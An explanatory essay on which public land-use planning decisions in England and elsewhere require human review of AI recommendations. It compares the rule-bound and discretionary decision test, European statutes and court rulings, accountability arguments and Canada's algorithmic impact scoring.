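# Which public planning decisions require human review of AI recommendations

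## Planning decisions and where AI enters them

Land-use planning is how public bodies decide what people may build and where. A local council usually does most of this work, acting as the planning authority. It employs planning officers, who assess proposals and then either recommend a decision or make one themselves. Many authorities now use software for parts of the job. A planning tool is any program, with or without AI, that helps to prepare, recommend or make a planning decision. Some tools only check forms or sort objections. Others produce a recommendation to approve a proposal, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. Human review means that a person with the power to change an AI recommendation examines it before it takes effect. Governments disagree about which planning decisions need human review.

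In England, the government is rewriting the rules on who decides planning applications while building an AI tool to help decide them.

### What planning authorities decide

Planning starts with a plan, which sets out where homes, shops and factories should go, often for fifteen years or more. Many countries do this by zoning, which gives each piece of land a list of permitted uses. English local plans instead contain site allocation policies. The UK Government's *Town and Country Planning (Local Planning) (England) Regulations 2012* define one as a policy that "allocates a site for a particular use or development". An allocation makes permission to build much easier to get, but does not grant it.

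Most planning work consists of individual applications for permission to build a particular thing on a particular site. Where a project is likely to have significant effects on the environment, the developer must also report on those effects, and the authority must take the report into account. In England, most of the largest schemes, such as power stations and motorways, go through a separate process for nationally significant infrastructure projects, in which a minister normally decides instead of the council. Planning Portal's *Planning news* (2025) reported that Parliament was debating changes to this process in the autumn of 2025.

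### One application, from form to appeal

A homeowner in England who wants to extend the back of the house makes a householder application, starting with a form and some drawings. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) counts more than 500,000 planning applications of all kinds a year. *Data-driven development management* (2026), by MHCLG's digital planning team, says that applicants enter information in different formats and leave out details, which officers then have to chase. AI can help by extracting data from documents and by validating applications, which means checking that they are complete. Much of this needs no AI. MHCLG is consulting until 30 December 2026 on a mandatory data standard, and if applications arrived as structured data, an ordinary program could spot missing fields.

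Next the authority publicises the application and neighbours comment. AI can summarise their comments, though a single extension may draw only two letters. The officer then assesses the proposal by finding the policies that apply, looking for constraints such as a conservation area, and often visiting the site. A prototype the government has been testing with three councils works mainly at this stage. According to MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), it triages applications, finds relevant policies and precedents, and flags constraints. The UK Government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times* describes another tool, Extract, which turns decades-old planning documents and maps into usable data.

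The next step is a report with reasons and a recommendation, and official descriptions of the prototype's role in it differ somewhat. MHCLG presents the prototype as relief from administrative work, with all the weighing left to the officer. Earlier, Planning Portal's *Planning news* of 6 November 2025 had described a system that would assess whether a proposal complies with policy and generate reasoned recommendations under officers' oversight. Under that earlier description, the officer would receive a drafted conclusion to agree with, rather than just a list of relevant policies to consider in reaching one.

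An officer or a committee of councillors makes the decision, and the authority issues a notice, which software can also draft. If the authority refuses permission, the homeowner can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate, a national body whose inspectors look at the case afresh. If it grants permission, the neighbours have no such right, as Putney.news' *Any say on your neighbour's proposed extension is quietly being axed* (2026) points out. They can go to court, but a court considers only whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was wise. Often, then, nobody has both the motive and the right to challenge a mistaken approval, as the homeowner does with a mistaken refusal.

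Householder cases matter to the AI debate because there are so many of them. The government's press release puts them at nearly 70% of applications. MHCLG's blog post puts them at around 70% of a planning officer's *workload*, which is a much stronger claim and probably a slip, since most of these cases are small. The government hopes to save time on them. *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) reports that PlanAssist, which Google DeepMind developed with the government for routine checks, has cut householder assessment times by up to 58%.

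### Summarising what the public thinks of a plan

Local plans attract far more comments than applications for extensions, and AI use is more advanced for plans. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, which serves two councils, worked with the University of Liverpool to build PlanAI, a language model trained on fifteen years of Cambridge's consultation responses. According to MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), the tool identifies which policy or chapter each part of a submission concerns, then summarises all the submissions together by chapter, policy or site. In its first trial, it summarised three consultations in 16 minutes, a task that had taken officers 18.5 hours.

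MHCLG then paid for tests with five more authorities. Its post *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports efficiency gains of around 90%, but also describes problems that this figure leaves out. Some authorities spent two to three weeks redacting responses, formatting data and rerunning the tool before they had anything usable. Greenwich, which had 3,000 comments from 600 respondents, found that the tool attached some comments to the wrong policies, and overlapping policies made this worse. Some early thematic reports did not distinguish issues raised by many people from those raised by few.

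That last fault is serious, even though PlanAI offers no recommendations and does not weigh one view against another. Under the 2012 regulations, as they stood in June 2024, an authority had to submit its plan with a summary of the main issues people had raised and an account of how the plan dealt with them. Whoever writes the summary decides what counts as a main issue. MHCLG's two posts give plenty of figures for time saved but no error rate, so it is hard to tell how often an objection is lost. Greater Cambridge added two safeguards. People can check and correct the summary of their comment as they submit it, and they can opt out of AI summarising. Around 5% opted out in the most recent local plan consultation, and officers analysed those responses by hand.

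Potts and Webb surveyed Welsh planners in spring 2025 for *Scoping the potential for digital planning to ease resource pressures*. They found that some authorities were starting to use AI to summarise consultation responses, while others still relied partly on paper.

### Rule-bound and discretionary decisions

A decision is rule-bound when its outcome follows from stated criteria once the facts are established. For example, England lets homeowners build some small extensions without applying for planning permission. A single-storey extension behind a detached house can normally reach four metres beyond the original rear wall, subject to height and other limits. A homeowner who wants proof can ask for a certificate of lawfulness. The officer compares the drawings with the limits, and if the extension meets them, the authority has to issue the certificate, even if the officer dislikes the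 design.

A decision is discretionary when the law lets the authority choose between outcomes. Suppose the extension has two storeys, is big enough to need permission, and stands next to a neighbour's kitchen window. The officer has to judge how much daylight the neighbour can fairly lose and whether the design suits the street. Two competent officers could lawfully reach different decisions.

The government has been pushing to make English planning more rule-bound. In *The new National Planning Policy Framework*, a letter to the Planning Inspectorate, planning minister Pennycook (2026) describes the national policy of August 2026 as a "more rules-based approach" to what kinds of development are acceptable in principle. But the policy's central test still requires authorities to weigh benefits against adverse effects, and they should approve such development unless the adverse effects would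 "substantially" outweigh the benefits. No list of criteria determines what is substantial, so somebody has to judge it.

Decisions at the rule-bound end also involve judgement. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that even software with hand-written rules moves discretion from officials, who exercised it case by case, into the code. For example, someone who programs a checker for rear extensions has to decide what counts as the "original" rear wall of a house that owners have altered four times, and that decision then applies to every house the software checks.

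### Three strengths of reservation

A reserved decision is a type of decision that a rule forbids leaving to a machine. The term is unrelated to "reserved matters" in English planning law, which are details that still need approval after an outline permission under the UK Government's procedure order for planning applications. Rules that reserve decisions come in three strengths.

The strictest rule is that nobody may use AI at all, even for reading and summarising. Greater Cambridge's opt-out does this on a small scale, for one person's comment rather than a whole class of decisions. A middling rule allows AI to advise but requires a human to decide. The weakest lets AI decide and has a human review the case only if somebody asks. This barely reserves the decision for a human, since the AI's decision stands unless someone objects, and much depends on who is entitled to ask. If the right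 to ask followed the English appeals system, the homeowner could demand a human review but the neighbour could not.

The middle rule covers a wide range of systems. Rystrøm and colleagues note that one system that "suggests" might produce a single risk score, while another might produce several paragraphs of text. An officer can read a score at a glance but may learn little about why the case received it. Several paragraphs of fluent reasoning give the officer more to check, but also more that could persuade them.

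### Sorting decisions before AI: the national scheme of delegation

In a 2015 paper, Mid Devon District Council set out how local government usually divides decisions. The full council sets the policy framework, and the council or its committees, not its executive, generally handle planning applications. In practice, officers decide most applications on the committees' behalf. The law firm Foot Anstey's *The National Scheme of Delegation* gives their share as 96%, a figure that has barely changed since 2014. Which cases went to councillors instead varied from place to place.

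England has now replaced those local arrangements with a single scheme, set out in the UK Government's *Town and Country Planning (Discharge of Local Planning Authority Functions) (England) Regulations* (2026). Ministers made the regulations on 15 July 2026, and they came into force on 31 October. Councils are already working under them. In *Changes to planning and highway committees*, Bailie (2026) reported on 4 November that Durham had replaced four planning committees, which had 48 seats in total, with a single committee of 11.

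The scheme has two main tiers, plus a separate track for cases in which the council has a stake.

| Type of application | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Householder applications; one to nine homes on less than half a hectare; minor commercial development; certificates of lawfulness | An officer, always |
| Schedule 2 | Larger developments; listed building consent; work on protected trees; permission for something already built | An officer, unless two nominated people agree that the case meets a criterion for going to committee |
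| Own-interest | Any of the above in which the council, a councillor or an officer is the applicant or has an interest | An officer, unless the same two people agree to send it to committee |

The two nominated people are a councillor and an officer, and either can block a referral by withholding agreement. They can refer a Schedule 2 case only if they think it raises an issue of economic, social or environmental significance to the local area, or a significant planning matter in light of the development plan and other relevant considerations. Own-interest cases have no set criterion. On all these matters, councils must have regard to the UK Government's statutory guidance, *Planning Committees and the National Scheme of Delegation of Planning Functions* (2026). A committee may have at most 13 members.

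Residents can still comment on applications, but according to Maidstone Borough Council's *Planning changes coming into force from 31 October* (2026), individual councillors and parish councils can no longer call a case in to committee. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, fears that the scheme could weaken local democracy. The regulations require a ministerial review by 31 October 2028, and the association wants it a year sooner, according to Eichler's *LGA urges earlier review of planning rules over democratic concerns* (2026).

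English law already determines who may take a planning decision by size, local significance and conflict of interest. It does not use the number of objections or how likely the decision-maker is to get a case wrong. The existing criteria are reasonable for dividing work between officers and politicians, but they may be poor for dividing it between officers and machines, where the chance of error matters a great deal.

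The scheme requires "an officer" to determine the application. An officer is a person, so on a plain reading these decisions already fall under the middling rule, under which AI may advise but a human decides. The regulations do not mention AI, but they also forbid an authority from limiting the officer's discretion over how to determine a case. A council would probably break this prohibition by ordering its officers to follow an AI tool's recommendations, but probably not by giving them the tool and more cases than they can handle.

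Councillors now decide almost no applications for extensions, just as AI is being introduced. Designing Buildings' *National Scheme of Delegation* (2026) reports that the ministry announced officer decisions for "straightforward" applications together with new AI to take administrative work off planners. If an AI recommendation on an extension is wrong, the officer is now usually the only person who can catch the error before the decision is issued.

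### Two examples and four views

Two imaginary tools help explain the disagreements. The extension tool reads a householder application and recommends approval or refusal. The flood-plain tool recommends which land in a flood-prone district to zone for housing (or "allocate", in English planning terms).

A single recommendation from the extension tool affects one household and a few neighbours. The homeowner can appeal against a refusal or submit a smaller design. An approval is harder to undo once the extension is built, but the harm is small, such as less light in a neighbour's kitchen. The decision involves some value judgement, but it is familiar and limited. The flood-plain tool may make only one set of recommendations in several years, but they affect thousands of future residents as well as people downstream. A housing estate is hard to move, and a mistake may not show until the first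 bad flood. Much of the work is technical, such as modelling where the water will go. But modelling cannot settle how much flood risk to accept in return for how many homes, or who should bear that risk.

The extension tool needs watching as well as the flood-plain tool, because a tool's errors can have serious consequences overall even when each decision is minor. An officer who misjudges daylight makes one mistake at a time, while a tool with the same flaw repeats it in every similar case, across every council that uses it.

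Views on where to require a human tend to fall into four groups. Some people would keep discretionary decisions for humans and leave rule-bound ones to machines if necessary. Others would go by the harm a mistake could do, either by scoring each system, as Canada's federal government does with its four impact levels, or by listing high-risk uses. A third group wants a human to decide every application, however small, with AI only assisting. A fourth would require human review for fewer decisions than any of the others, arguing that it takes time and money and often catches less than its defenders suppose.

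## The view that discretionary decisions belong to humans

According to the first of the four views, software may take rule-bound decisions, but a person must take discretionary ones. Software could therefore issue a certificate of lawfulness for a small rear extension. It could not grant or refuse permission for a two-storey extension beside a neighbour's kitchen, even if a mistake in either case would do much the same damage.

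This view is attractive partly because it is practical to apply. Administrative lawyers have long separated rule-bound powers from discretionary ones, and a planning authority can usually tell which kind it is using by reading the statute, without estimating how much harm a tool might do. The deeper attraction is the claim that legislators leave a choice open because they cannot foresee every case, and give it to someone who can look at the case and answer for the result.

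### The reserve of humanity

The Barcelona law professor Ponce Solé (2024) develops this claim in detail in *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial*. He calls it the "reserve of humanity" (*reserva de humanidad*), meaning a decision by legislators to forbid AI in certain areas. It is modeled on an older Spanish rule that only career civil servants may exercise certain public powers, because their protected status helps them resist political pressure. The idea has spread to Italy, where Gallone published a book on the *riserva di umanità* in 2023.

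Ponce Solé argues that an official with discretion has a duty to look for the best answer in the case at hand. Spanish lawyers traditionally described discretion as freedom to choose between options the law treats as equally acceptable. Ponce Solé bases the duty on Europeans' right to good administration, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists and which Spain's Supreme Court finds implicit in the constitution. That right obliges officials to gather the information they need, weigh every relevant factor, ignore irrelevant ones and give reasons consistent with the case file. Whether a machine can perform this duty depends on how it works, so Ponce Solé considers two kinds of software separately.

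Software with hand-written rules conflicts with the rule against fettering discretion. An authority fetters its discretion when it commits to a fixed rule and stops considering individual cases. The leading English authority is the British Oxygen case. The Board of Trade had a policy of refusing investment grants on items costing less than £25, which excluded the company's gas cylinders. The House of Lords accepted the policy, but only because officials had remained willing to listen. The judges said that anyone with a discretion must not "shut his ears" to an application. Ponce Solé finds a Spanish parallel in a 2015 Supreme Court judgment on medicine prices. Parliament had given the administration discretion to revise certain prices, and a government decree made the revision an automatic calculation based on a single parameter. The court annulled that part of the decree.

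A planning tool could break the rule in the same way. Suppose a council programs a tool to refuse any house extension that takes more than a fifth of the daylight from a neighbour's kitchen. The tool would refuse such an extension even if the kitchen had a second, larger window on the other side, unless its programmers had allowed for second windows.

Statistical systems, which learn patterns from past data, are less rigid, but Ponce Solé argues first that they lack empathy, meaning the capacity to understand another person's situation. Empathy helps an official to be impartial because it lets them see a case from several positions. An applicant's disability, poverty or honest mistake can be a relevant factor, and an official who fails to grasp it has not weighed everything the law requires. On this argument, machines can only imitate such understanding because they do not fall ill, grow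 old or die. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the first chatbot in 1966, warned a decade later against giving computers work that needs real empathy, such as judging.

The second argument against statistical systems concerns unusual cases. Ponce Solé holds that hand-written rules give a machine deduction (applying a rule to a case) and statistics give it induction (drawing a pattern from many cases), but neither gives it abduction. The American philosopher Charles Peirce added this third kind of reasoning, which looks for the explanation that would best account for a puzzling fact. For example, drawings might show an "extension" with its own front door, its own electricity meter and no opening into the house. An experienced officer will suspect a separate flat, although no rule lists those clues and few past files contain them.

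The last step is about procedure. Spanish law entitles people to a hearing before a decision that affects them, and to a reasoned response if they comment in a public consultation. Ponce Solé concludes that a human has to consider what they say. The authority must also give reasons for its decision, in terms of facts, law and the public interest. If nobody can follow how a system reached its result, a technical account of how it works will not supply those reasons. Ponce Solé (2025) restates the argument in *El derecho a una buena administración, la automatización, los sistemas algorítmicos* and adds a 2022 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on airline passenger data. The directive in that case required authorities to set their screening criteria in advance, and the court held that this ruled out self-learning systems that could change the criteria without human control.

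Ponce Solé would not allow full automation of any decision that requires a hearing, even a rule-bound one. AI may support a human decision-maker in every case. Legislators could make exceptions to the reserve of decisions for humans if they did so expressly and justified them.

Approving an urban plan is a common example of a decision reserved for humans. A notice of Ponce Solé's book *El Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial de la Unión Europea de 2024* (2025) uses it as an example of a decision that AI may support but not make, and mentions that Vienna, Madrid and Vitoria are exploring AI for building permits. According to *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), German scholars also count planning acts among those that an authority certainly cannot automate, because such acts require balancing interests.

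### The test in national law

Germany adopted the test in 2017, when it added § 35a to its Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, VwVfG). The table lists § 35a with four other statutory provisions and two high court rulings. Quoted words are translations.

| Rule | Operative test | May software decide alone? | May AI advise a human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, VwVfG § 35a | A legal provision permits it and there is "neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation" | Only in rule-bound cases | Yes |
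| South Korea, General Act on Public Administration, art. 20 | An Act provides for it and the decision involves no discretion | Only in rule-bound cases | Yes |
| Catalonia, Law 26/2010, art. 44 | The authority can adopt the act using "programming based on objective criteria and parameters" | Only where such criteria exist | Yes |
| Spain, Law 40/2015, art. 41 | An act is automated if no public employee "has intervened directly" | Yes, if the authority names the bodies responsible | Yes |
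| Italy, Law 132/2025, art. 14 | AI has an "instrumental and supporting" role and a person remains solely responsible | No, where the software is AI | Yes, if the person keeps the power to decide |
| Italian Council of State, judgment 8472/2019 | A person can check, confirm or reject the algorithm's result | No | Yes, if the authority can explain the algorithm |
| French Constitutional Council, decision 2018-765 DC | An algorithm that can revise its own rules without "control and validation" is not the sole basis of an individual decision | Not if it revises its own rules | Yes |

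The German wording, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, refers to both discretion and a margin of appreciation. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met. A margin of appreciation is room to judge whether a condition is met, and courts review that judgment only lightly. An authority may fully automate a decision only if it has neither and a specific legal provision allows it. Few decisions have qualified, though Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer mention broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration.

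The consequences of breaking the German rule depend on whether the decision called for discretion. A fully automated decision without a legal basis is unlawful but normally still valid, and a court may treat the fault as a harmless procedural error. If the decision called for discretion, however, nobody has exercised it, and this substantive fault may make the decision void. A companion rule in § 24 requires authorities that automate decisions to consider relevant facts that a party supplies and the automatic procedure would miss.

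Article 41 of Spain's national law does not exclude discretionary decisions from automation, although the law is often listed with Germany's. The article defines automated action and requires authorities to say which bodies are responsible for it. Ponce Solé wants parliament to add a limit on discretionary decisions. Spain's non-binding Charter of Digital Rights (2021) would reserve these decisions to people unless a rule provides otherwise. Catalonia has a binding limit in article 44 of Law 26/2010, which the Catalan parliament left unchanged when it amended the law in November 2025 (BOE, *Ley 9/2025, de 13 de noviembre, de modificación de la Ley 26/2010*, 2025).

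Ponce Solé quotes rules adopted by the Barcelona Port Authority in 2023 that make it clearer what "objective criteria" means in practice. The port may automate a decision on an application only if it has formally approved and published the criteria. According to the preamble, users should be able to foresee the outcome before they apply. Foreseeability would be a good working test for a planning authority too. A homeowner with a tape measure can predict whether the authority will grant a certificate of lawfulness, but not whether it will approve a two-storey extension.

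The Italian reserve of humanity differs in that it does not depend on whether a decision is discretionary. The 2019 case concerned an algorithm that the education ministry had used to assign teachers to schools. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, saw no reason in principle to confine algorithms to rule-bound decisions. For both rule-bound and discretionary decisions, it required that people can know how the algorithm works, that a human can confirm or reject the result, and that the algorithm does not discriminate. A 2020 judgment of the same court, also quoted by Ponce Solé, finds algorithms especially useful in standardised procedures with no discretionary assessment, but does not limit them to those procedures. The AI law of September 2025, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025),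 keeps a person in charge of every administrative decision that uses AI. A certificate of lawfulness would therefore fall within the Italian reserve.

France bases its limit on the type of technology and bans self-revising algorithms. The ban may not cover a language model that its supplier has trained once and then frozen, because the model does not rewrite its own rules while an authority uses it. The Constitutional Council also required the authority to be able to explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm treated their case, and this duty might restrict the use of such a model.

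These rules do little to limit recommendations. German law does not strongly restrict decision support, though Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may stop using their discretion and accept whatever the software proposes. The Italian statute comes closest to a limit, because a person who merely signs has arguably not kept the power to decide. Ponce Solé reports that the European Ombudsman went further in suggestions to the European Commission in 2024. EU institutions may delegate only clearly defined powers whose use they can check against objective criteria. The Ombudsman reasoned that using an AI system that can "significantly influence" decisions might amount to delegation, even if an official remains formally in charge. The suggestion does not bind councils, but it addresses the ordinary situation in planning, where an officer signs a decision that software has proposed.

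### Accountability and values

Much of the reserve of humanity rests on what machines cannot do. Two newer arguments try to reach a similar conclusion without that premise.

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, describe a "non-delegable core" of government decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need moral judgement in context that nobody could fully specify in advance. They argue that a human must be present in the act of making these decisions, and that supervising from a distance or reviewing results afterwards is not enough. Someone must answer for the decision, and only a person or a human institution can be sanctioned, removed or overruled in the relevant sense. This argument does not depend on the quality of the machine's output, and Engin and colleagues leave open whether human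 judgement is any better.

Engin and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that humans wrote the rules, so decisions made under them are human too. They reply that these are exactly the decisions that rules written in advance do not settle, and that rule-makers are not responsible for situations they never considered. The second is that another AI could check the first. They reply that this only adds a step, since the process still does not end with a person who can bear responsibility. The third, which they find hardest, is that a good algorithm may be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and challenge. They agree, but argue that these qualities improve the decision without establishing who is accountable for it.

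As an AI system performs better, officials find it harder to justify disagreeing with it and face more pressure to let it decide. A more capable extension tool would therefore make the problem worse. Engin and colleagues call this the accountability-capability paradox, and they think only the design of institutions can deal with it.

The other argument, about values, holds that AI should clarify the trade-offs in a public decision and leave people to settle them. The flood-plain tool would show that one set of sites yields 400 more homes than another and puts 90 more households at risk in a severe flood, but it would leave people to rank the two sets. Any ranking depends on how much weight homes get relative to flood risk, and somebody has to choose that weight, whether it is a programmer who sets it directly or a council whose past plans the model learned from. Critics call it "values laundering"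 when a contested choice of this kind is built into a system and the result looks like a technical finding. The Italian Council of State described this effect in 2019, writing that algorithmic decisions take on an "aura of neutrality".

The values argument limits the advice an AI tool may give, unlike most of the statutes. Under this argument, a planning tool could present options with their consequences, but not a single recommended site list based on weights that nobody on the council had chosen. The implications for the extension tool are less clear. A recommendation to refuse also involves a trade-off between a family's space and a neighbour's light, but published policy may already have settled most of it.

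### Decisions that mix rules and judgement

This view is hard to apply because few planning decisions are wholly discretionary or wholly free of discretion. An officer assessing a two-storey extension first establishes facts, such as its height and its distance from the boundary, then applies rules that leave little room for judgement, and only then judges its design and its effect on light. If one discretionary element makes the whole decision discretionary, humans would have to decide nearly all planning permissions, and the test would hardly help to identify which ones need a human.

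In German law, the line between rule-bound and discretionary decisions can be awkward to draw. Some legal phrases, such as "prevailing public interest", have in theory one correct meaning that a court can fully review. A decision that depends on such a phrase is rule-bound, but it is plainly not a matter of calculation. Some scholars want to read § 35a as excluding these decisions from automation too, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer acknowledge that nothing in the provision's history supports this. Conversely, an authority may have discretion on paper but only one lawful option in practice. German lawyers say that its discretion has shrunk to zero, and automation may then be lawful. But in planning, it usually takes judgement to determine that only one option is lawful.

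Defenders can reply that the test should apply to each part of a decision separately. Software would measure the extension and check it against the fixed limits, and the officer would weigh the remaining considerations.

That is close to how MHCLG describes its own prototype. The division is sensible, but the officer's judgement depends on which policies the software finds. If it misses the one on daylight, the officer will weigh the case without it and may never know. Splitting the decision keeps the final judgement human only if the officer can also question what the software has gathered.

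The test can also fail for rule-bound decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts automatically, largely by averaging people's annual income. Engin and colleagues use it to show how human review disappeared step by step, until hundreds of thousands of people had received debts later found unlawful. Calculating a debt looks rule-bound, so a test based on discretion might have allowed the scheme to be automated. Germany's requirement for a specific legal provision offers some protection, since legislators would at least have to consider the scheme first.

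### Discretion exercised in advance

Other Spanish lawyers object more sharply. Gamero, whom Ponce Solé quotes at length, sees no doctrinal obstacle to automating discretion. The law gives an authority room to adapt to circumstances, and designing a good system may be the best way to adapt. On this argument, the officials who choose the criteria exercise the discretion, but do so a single time for all cases. The wider case for automation builds on this argument.

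Planning authorities already exercise much of their discretion in advance, through local plans and documents such as council design guides on extensions. A 2022 Estonian bill would have allowed automation where an authority could adequately spell out its discretion in an internal guideline. German lawyers treat decisions under such guidelines as a borderline case. Bavaria has gone further than the other German states by dropping the discretion test for its own authorities. It instead requires them to check their algorithms regularly and to offer people non-digital advice and hearings.

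The best reply is the fettering rule itself, which lets authorities adopt policies but forbids them to refuse to hear a case for an exception. English planning law has the same structure, since officers must follow the development plan unless material considerations indicate otherwise. The Estonian lawyer Pilving, whom Ponce Solé cites, concludes that an automated proposal can only be provisional, and that the authority must depart from it when unforeseen circumstances make that fair. So software may apply the council's daylight policy, provided someone can notice an exception, such as a kitchen with a second window.

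This reply seems right, but it shows only that every discretionary case needs a way out of the policy and somebody who can recognise when to use it. It does not show that a person must decide every such case from the beginning. A list of exceptions in the code would not be enough, since it would have the same gaps as the policy. Whether a capable AI could recognise the exceptions depends on what AI can do, and the reserve of humanity is weakest on that question.

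### What AI could not do in 2024

Ponce Solé finished the main study in December 2023, updated it in March 2024, and limited its claims to the technology of the time. In a footnote, Ponce Solé allows that machines might one day acquire something like empathy, but expects no change in the short or medium term.

The claim that AI cannot perform abduction has held up least well. Language models now routinely work out from a few symptoms why an unfamiliar program fails, which is reasoning to the best explanation in the ordinary sense. A current model shown the drawings with the separate front door and electricity meter could well suggest that the extension is really a flat, though it might also miss this, as a tired officer might.

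The empathy claim is harder to assess. Nobody has shown that a language model feels anything, but Ponce Solé describes the duty of good administration as a duty to weigh relevant factors. A model can identify from a letter that the applicant's daughter uses a wheelchair and explain why a ground-floor bedroom matters. Feeling may be unnecessary if the duty is only to weigh such factors. An entitlement to a decision by someone who could be in the applicant's position could not be met by improving the software, but that entitlement is a separate moral claim and needs its own defence.

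The procedural step of the argument is stronger, but it has a gap. A right to a hearing clearly requires the authority to consider what people say. Whether a *human* must consider it is part of what the argument is meant to prove. Models can now write fluent reasons for a recommendation, but those reasons may not describe what actually produced it. An officer who checks and adopts them can at least defend them as the authority's own.

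Defenders of this view can argue from precaution that legislators should reserve discretionary decisions for humans until there is good evidence from planning itself, and that general improvements in AI are not that evidence. They can also rely on accountability, as Engin and colleagues do. The accountability argument is stronger because better models do not weaken it, but it changes the test for which decisions need a human. Somebody must also answer for a wrong certificate of lawfulness, which is not a discretionary decision. Two of the four criteria for the non-delegable core, fundamental rights and irreversible consequences, concern what is at stake more than whether the law leaves a choice. A defender who relies on accountability has therefore moved some way towards sorting decisions by the harm they could do.

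### The two tools under this test

Whether a human must decide depends on the type of application the extension tool is processing. When a homeowner asks for a certificate of lawfulness, the German and South Korean tests would allow full automation if a statute provided for it. The Catalan test would probably allow it too, but the Italian test would still require a person. If the extension needs planning permission, the officer must weigh light and design, so the German and South Korean rules would require a human decision. German scholars also exclude automation where third parties must take part in the decision, which would apply here because the neighbours have a right to comment.

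Catalonia's wording is more permissive, because a council could set a number for "acceptable loss of light" and then say that its criteria are objective. The fettering rule would be the main obstacle, and the council could comply by sending any case with an unusual feature to an officer. None of these systems would make the tool unlawful merely because it recommended approval or refusal.

The flood-plain case involves adopting a plan, which is the standard example of a reserved decision. It also fits the non-delegable core, because building an estate is close to irreversible and no formula settles how much risk is fair. Yet several of the statutes would barely apply to it. Section 35a covers administrative acts, which are decisions in individual cases, whereas a German municipality normally adopts its binding land-use plan as a by-law. The French ruling also concerns individual decisions.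 Humans still decide on plans mostly because of the older rule that an elected council must vote on them.

A council vote satisfies a rule that reserves the decision for humans, even if the councillors receive one list of sites and approve it without change. By then the AI tool may have determined which sites they saw and how many homes justified a given flood risk. Under the argument that humans should make these value judgments, a councillor or officer would have to choose between several site lists, with the weights behind each one available, and be able to explain the choice.

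## Scoring the possible harm: Canada's four impact levels

Supporters of the second view would sort decisions by how many people a mistake could hurt, how badly, and whether anyone could put it right. They care less about whether the law leaves the authority a choice. Robodebt shows why this view is attractive. A test based on discretion might have let the scheme through, but anyone who had first considered what a false debt does to a person on benefits would have had reason to stop.

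The United States and the European Union apply this view by listing uses that count as high-risk. Canada's federal government instead scores each system with a questionnaire, and the score determines whether a human must make the final decision.

### Which systems the directive covers

The rules are in the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019. It comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive binds about 97 federal institutions. It does not bind provinces or municipalities, which do nearly all of Canada's land-use planning, so city councils do not have to score their planning tools this way. A federal department that used such tools to issue building permits on federal land would have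 to score them.

The directive applies to administrative decisions, which officials make under legal powers and which affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. One of the guide's examples is assessing a permit application. Software falls within the directive even if it only assists an officer. The guide's examples include a system that recommends whether to approve or deny a benefit, and one that only summarises information about the applicant. Most of the European rules on discretion do not regulate this kind of support. The English prototype that finds policies and flags constraints would probably be in scope if a Canadian department used it, even though officers do all the weighing.

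The directive excludes software that applies straightforward legal criteria or checks that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field. A program that compared a rear extension with the four-metre limit might therefore not need to be scored. Departments still have to distinguish applying a rule from exercising judgement to decide which systems to score, and they could get this wrong. Robodebt's designers, for example, might have described averaging someone's annual income as simple arithmetic.

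The directive also excludes policy decisions, although the guide encourages departments to comply voluntarily when AI supports such decisions. A zoning plan sets rules for land in general and does not decide any one person's application, so the flood-plain tool would probably be exempt even if a federal department ran it.

### From answers to a level

A department whose system is in scope must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The current version, described in the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, up from 51 and 34 in an earlier version. The table shows how the risk points are divided, with sample topics from the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

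| Area | Sample topics | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Public scrutiny, frequent litigation, disadvantaged groups | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, developer, accountability | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Trade secrecy, difficulty of explaining results | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | Type of decision, such as permits or benefits | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Reversibility, duration, effects on health, money and ecosystems | 20 | 52 |
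| Data | Personal information, security classification, unstructured text and images | 16 | 55 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 |

The points add up to a raw impact score. The mitigation answers can earn another 77 points, for steps such as consulting outsiders, testing data for bias and keeping an audit trail. If a department earns less than 80% of those points, they have no effect. If it earns 80% or more, which takes 62 points, it deducts 15% from the raw score:

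current score = raw score, or 0.85 × raw score with at least 62 mitigation points

The current score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I (0% to 25%) means little or no impact, Level II (26% to 50%) moderate impact, Level III (51% to 75%) high impact, and Level IV (76% to 100%) very high impact.

Data carries more points than impact. A system that scored all 52 impact points and nothing elsewhere would reach 31%, which is only Level II. Scoring every point except those for data would bring it to 67%, so it could not reach Level IV without data points. This weighting makes some sense for benefits and immigration, where the software processes personal files. It suits planning less well, because a flood map contains no personal information.

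### What each level requires

The table below follows the draft in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), written for the latest review. The wording the government adopted in 2025 may differ in detail.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Software may decide alone; people check quality and can override it | Same as Level I | A human reviews the output and makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
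| Peer review | None | At least one outside expert | At least one outside expert | At least two outside experts |
| Notice | Plain-language notice to clients | Same as Level I | Notice that also directs clients to a published explanation | Same as Level III |
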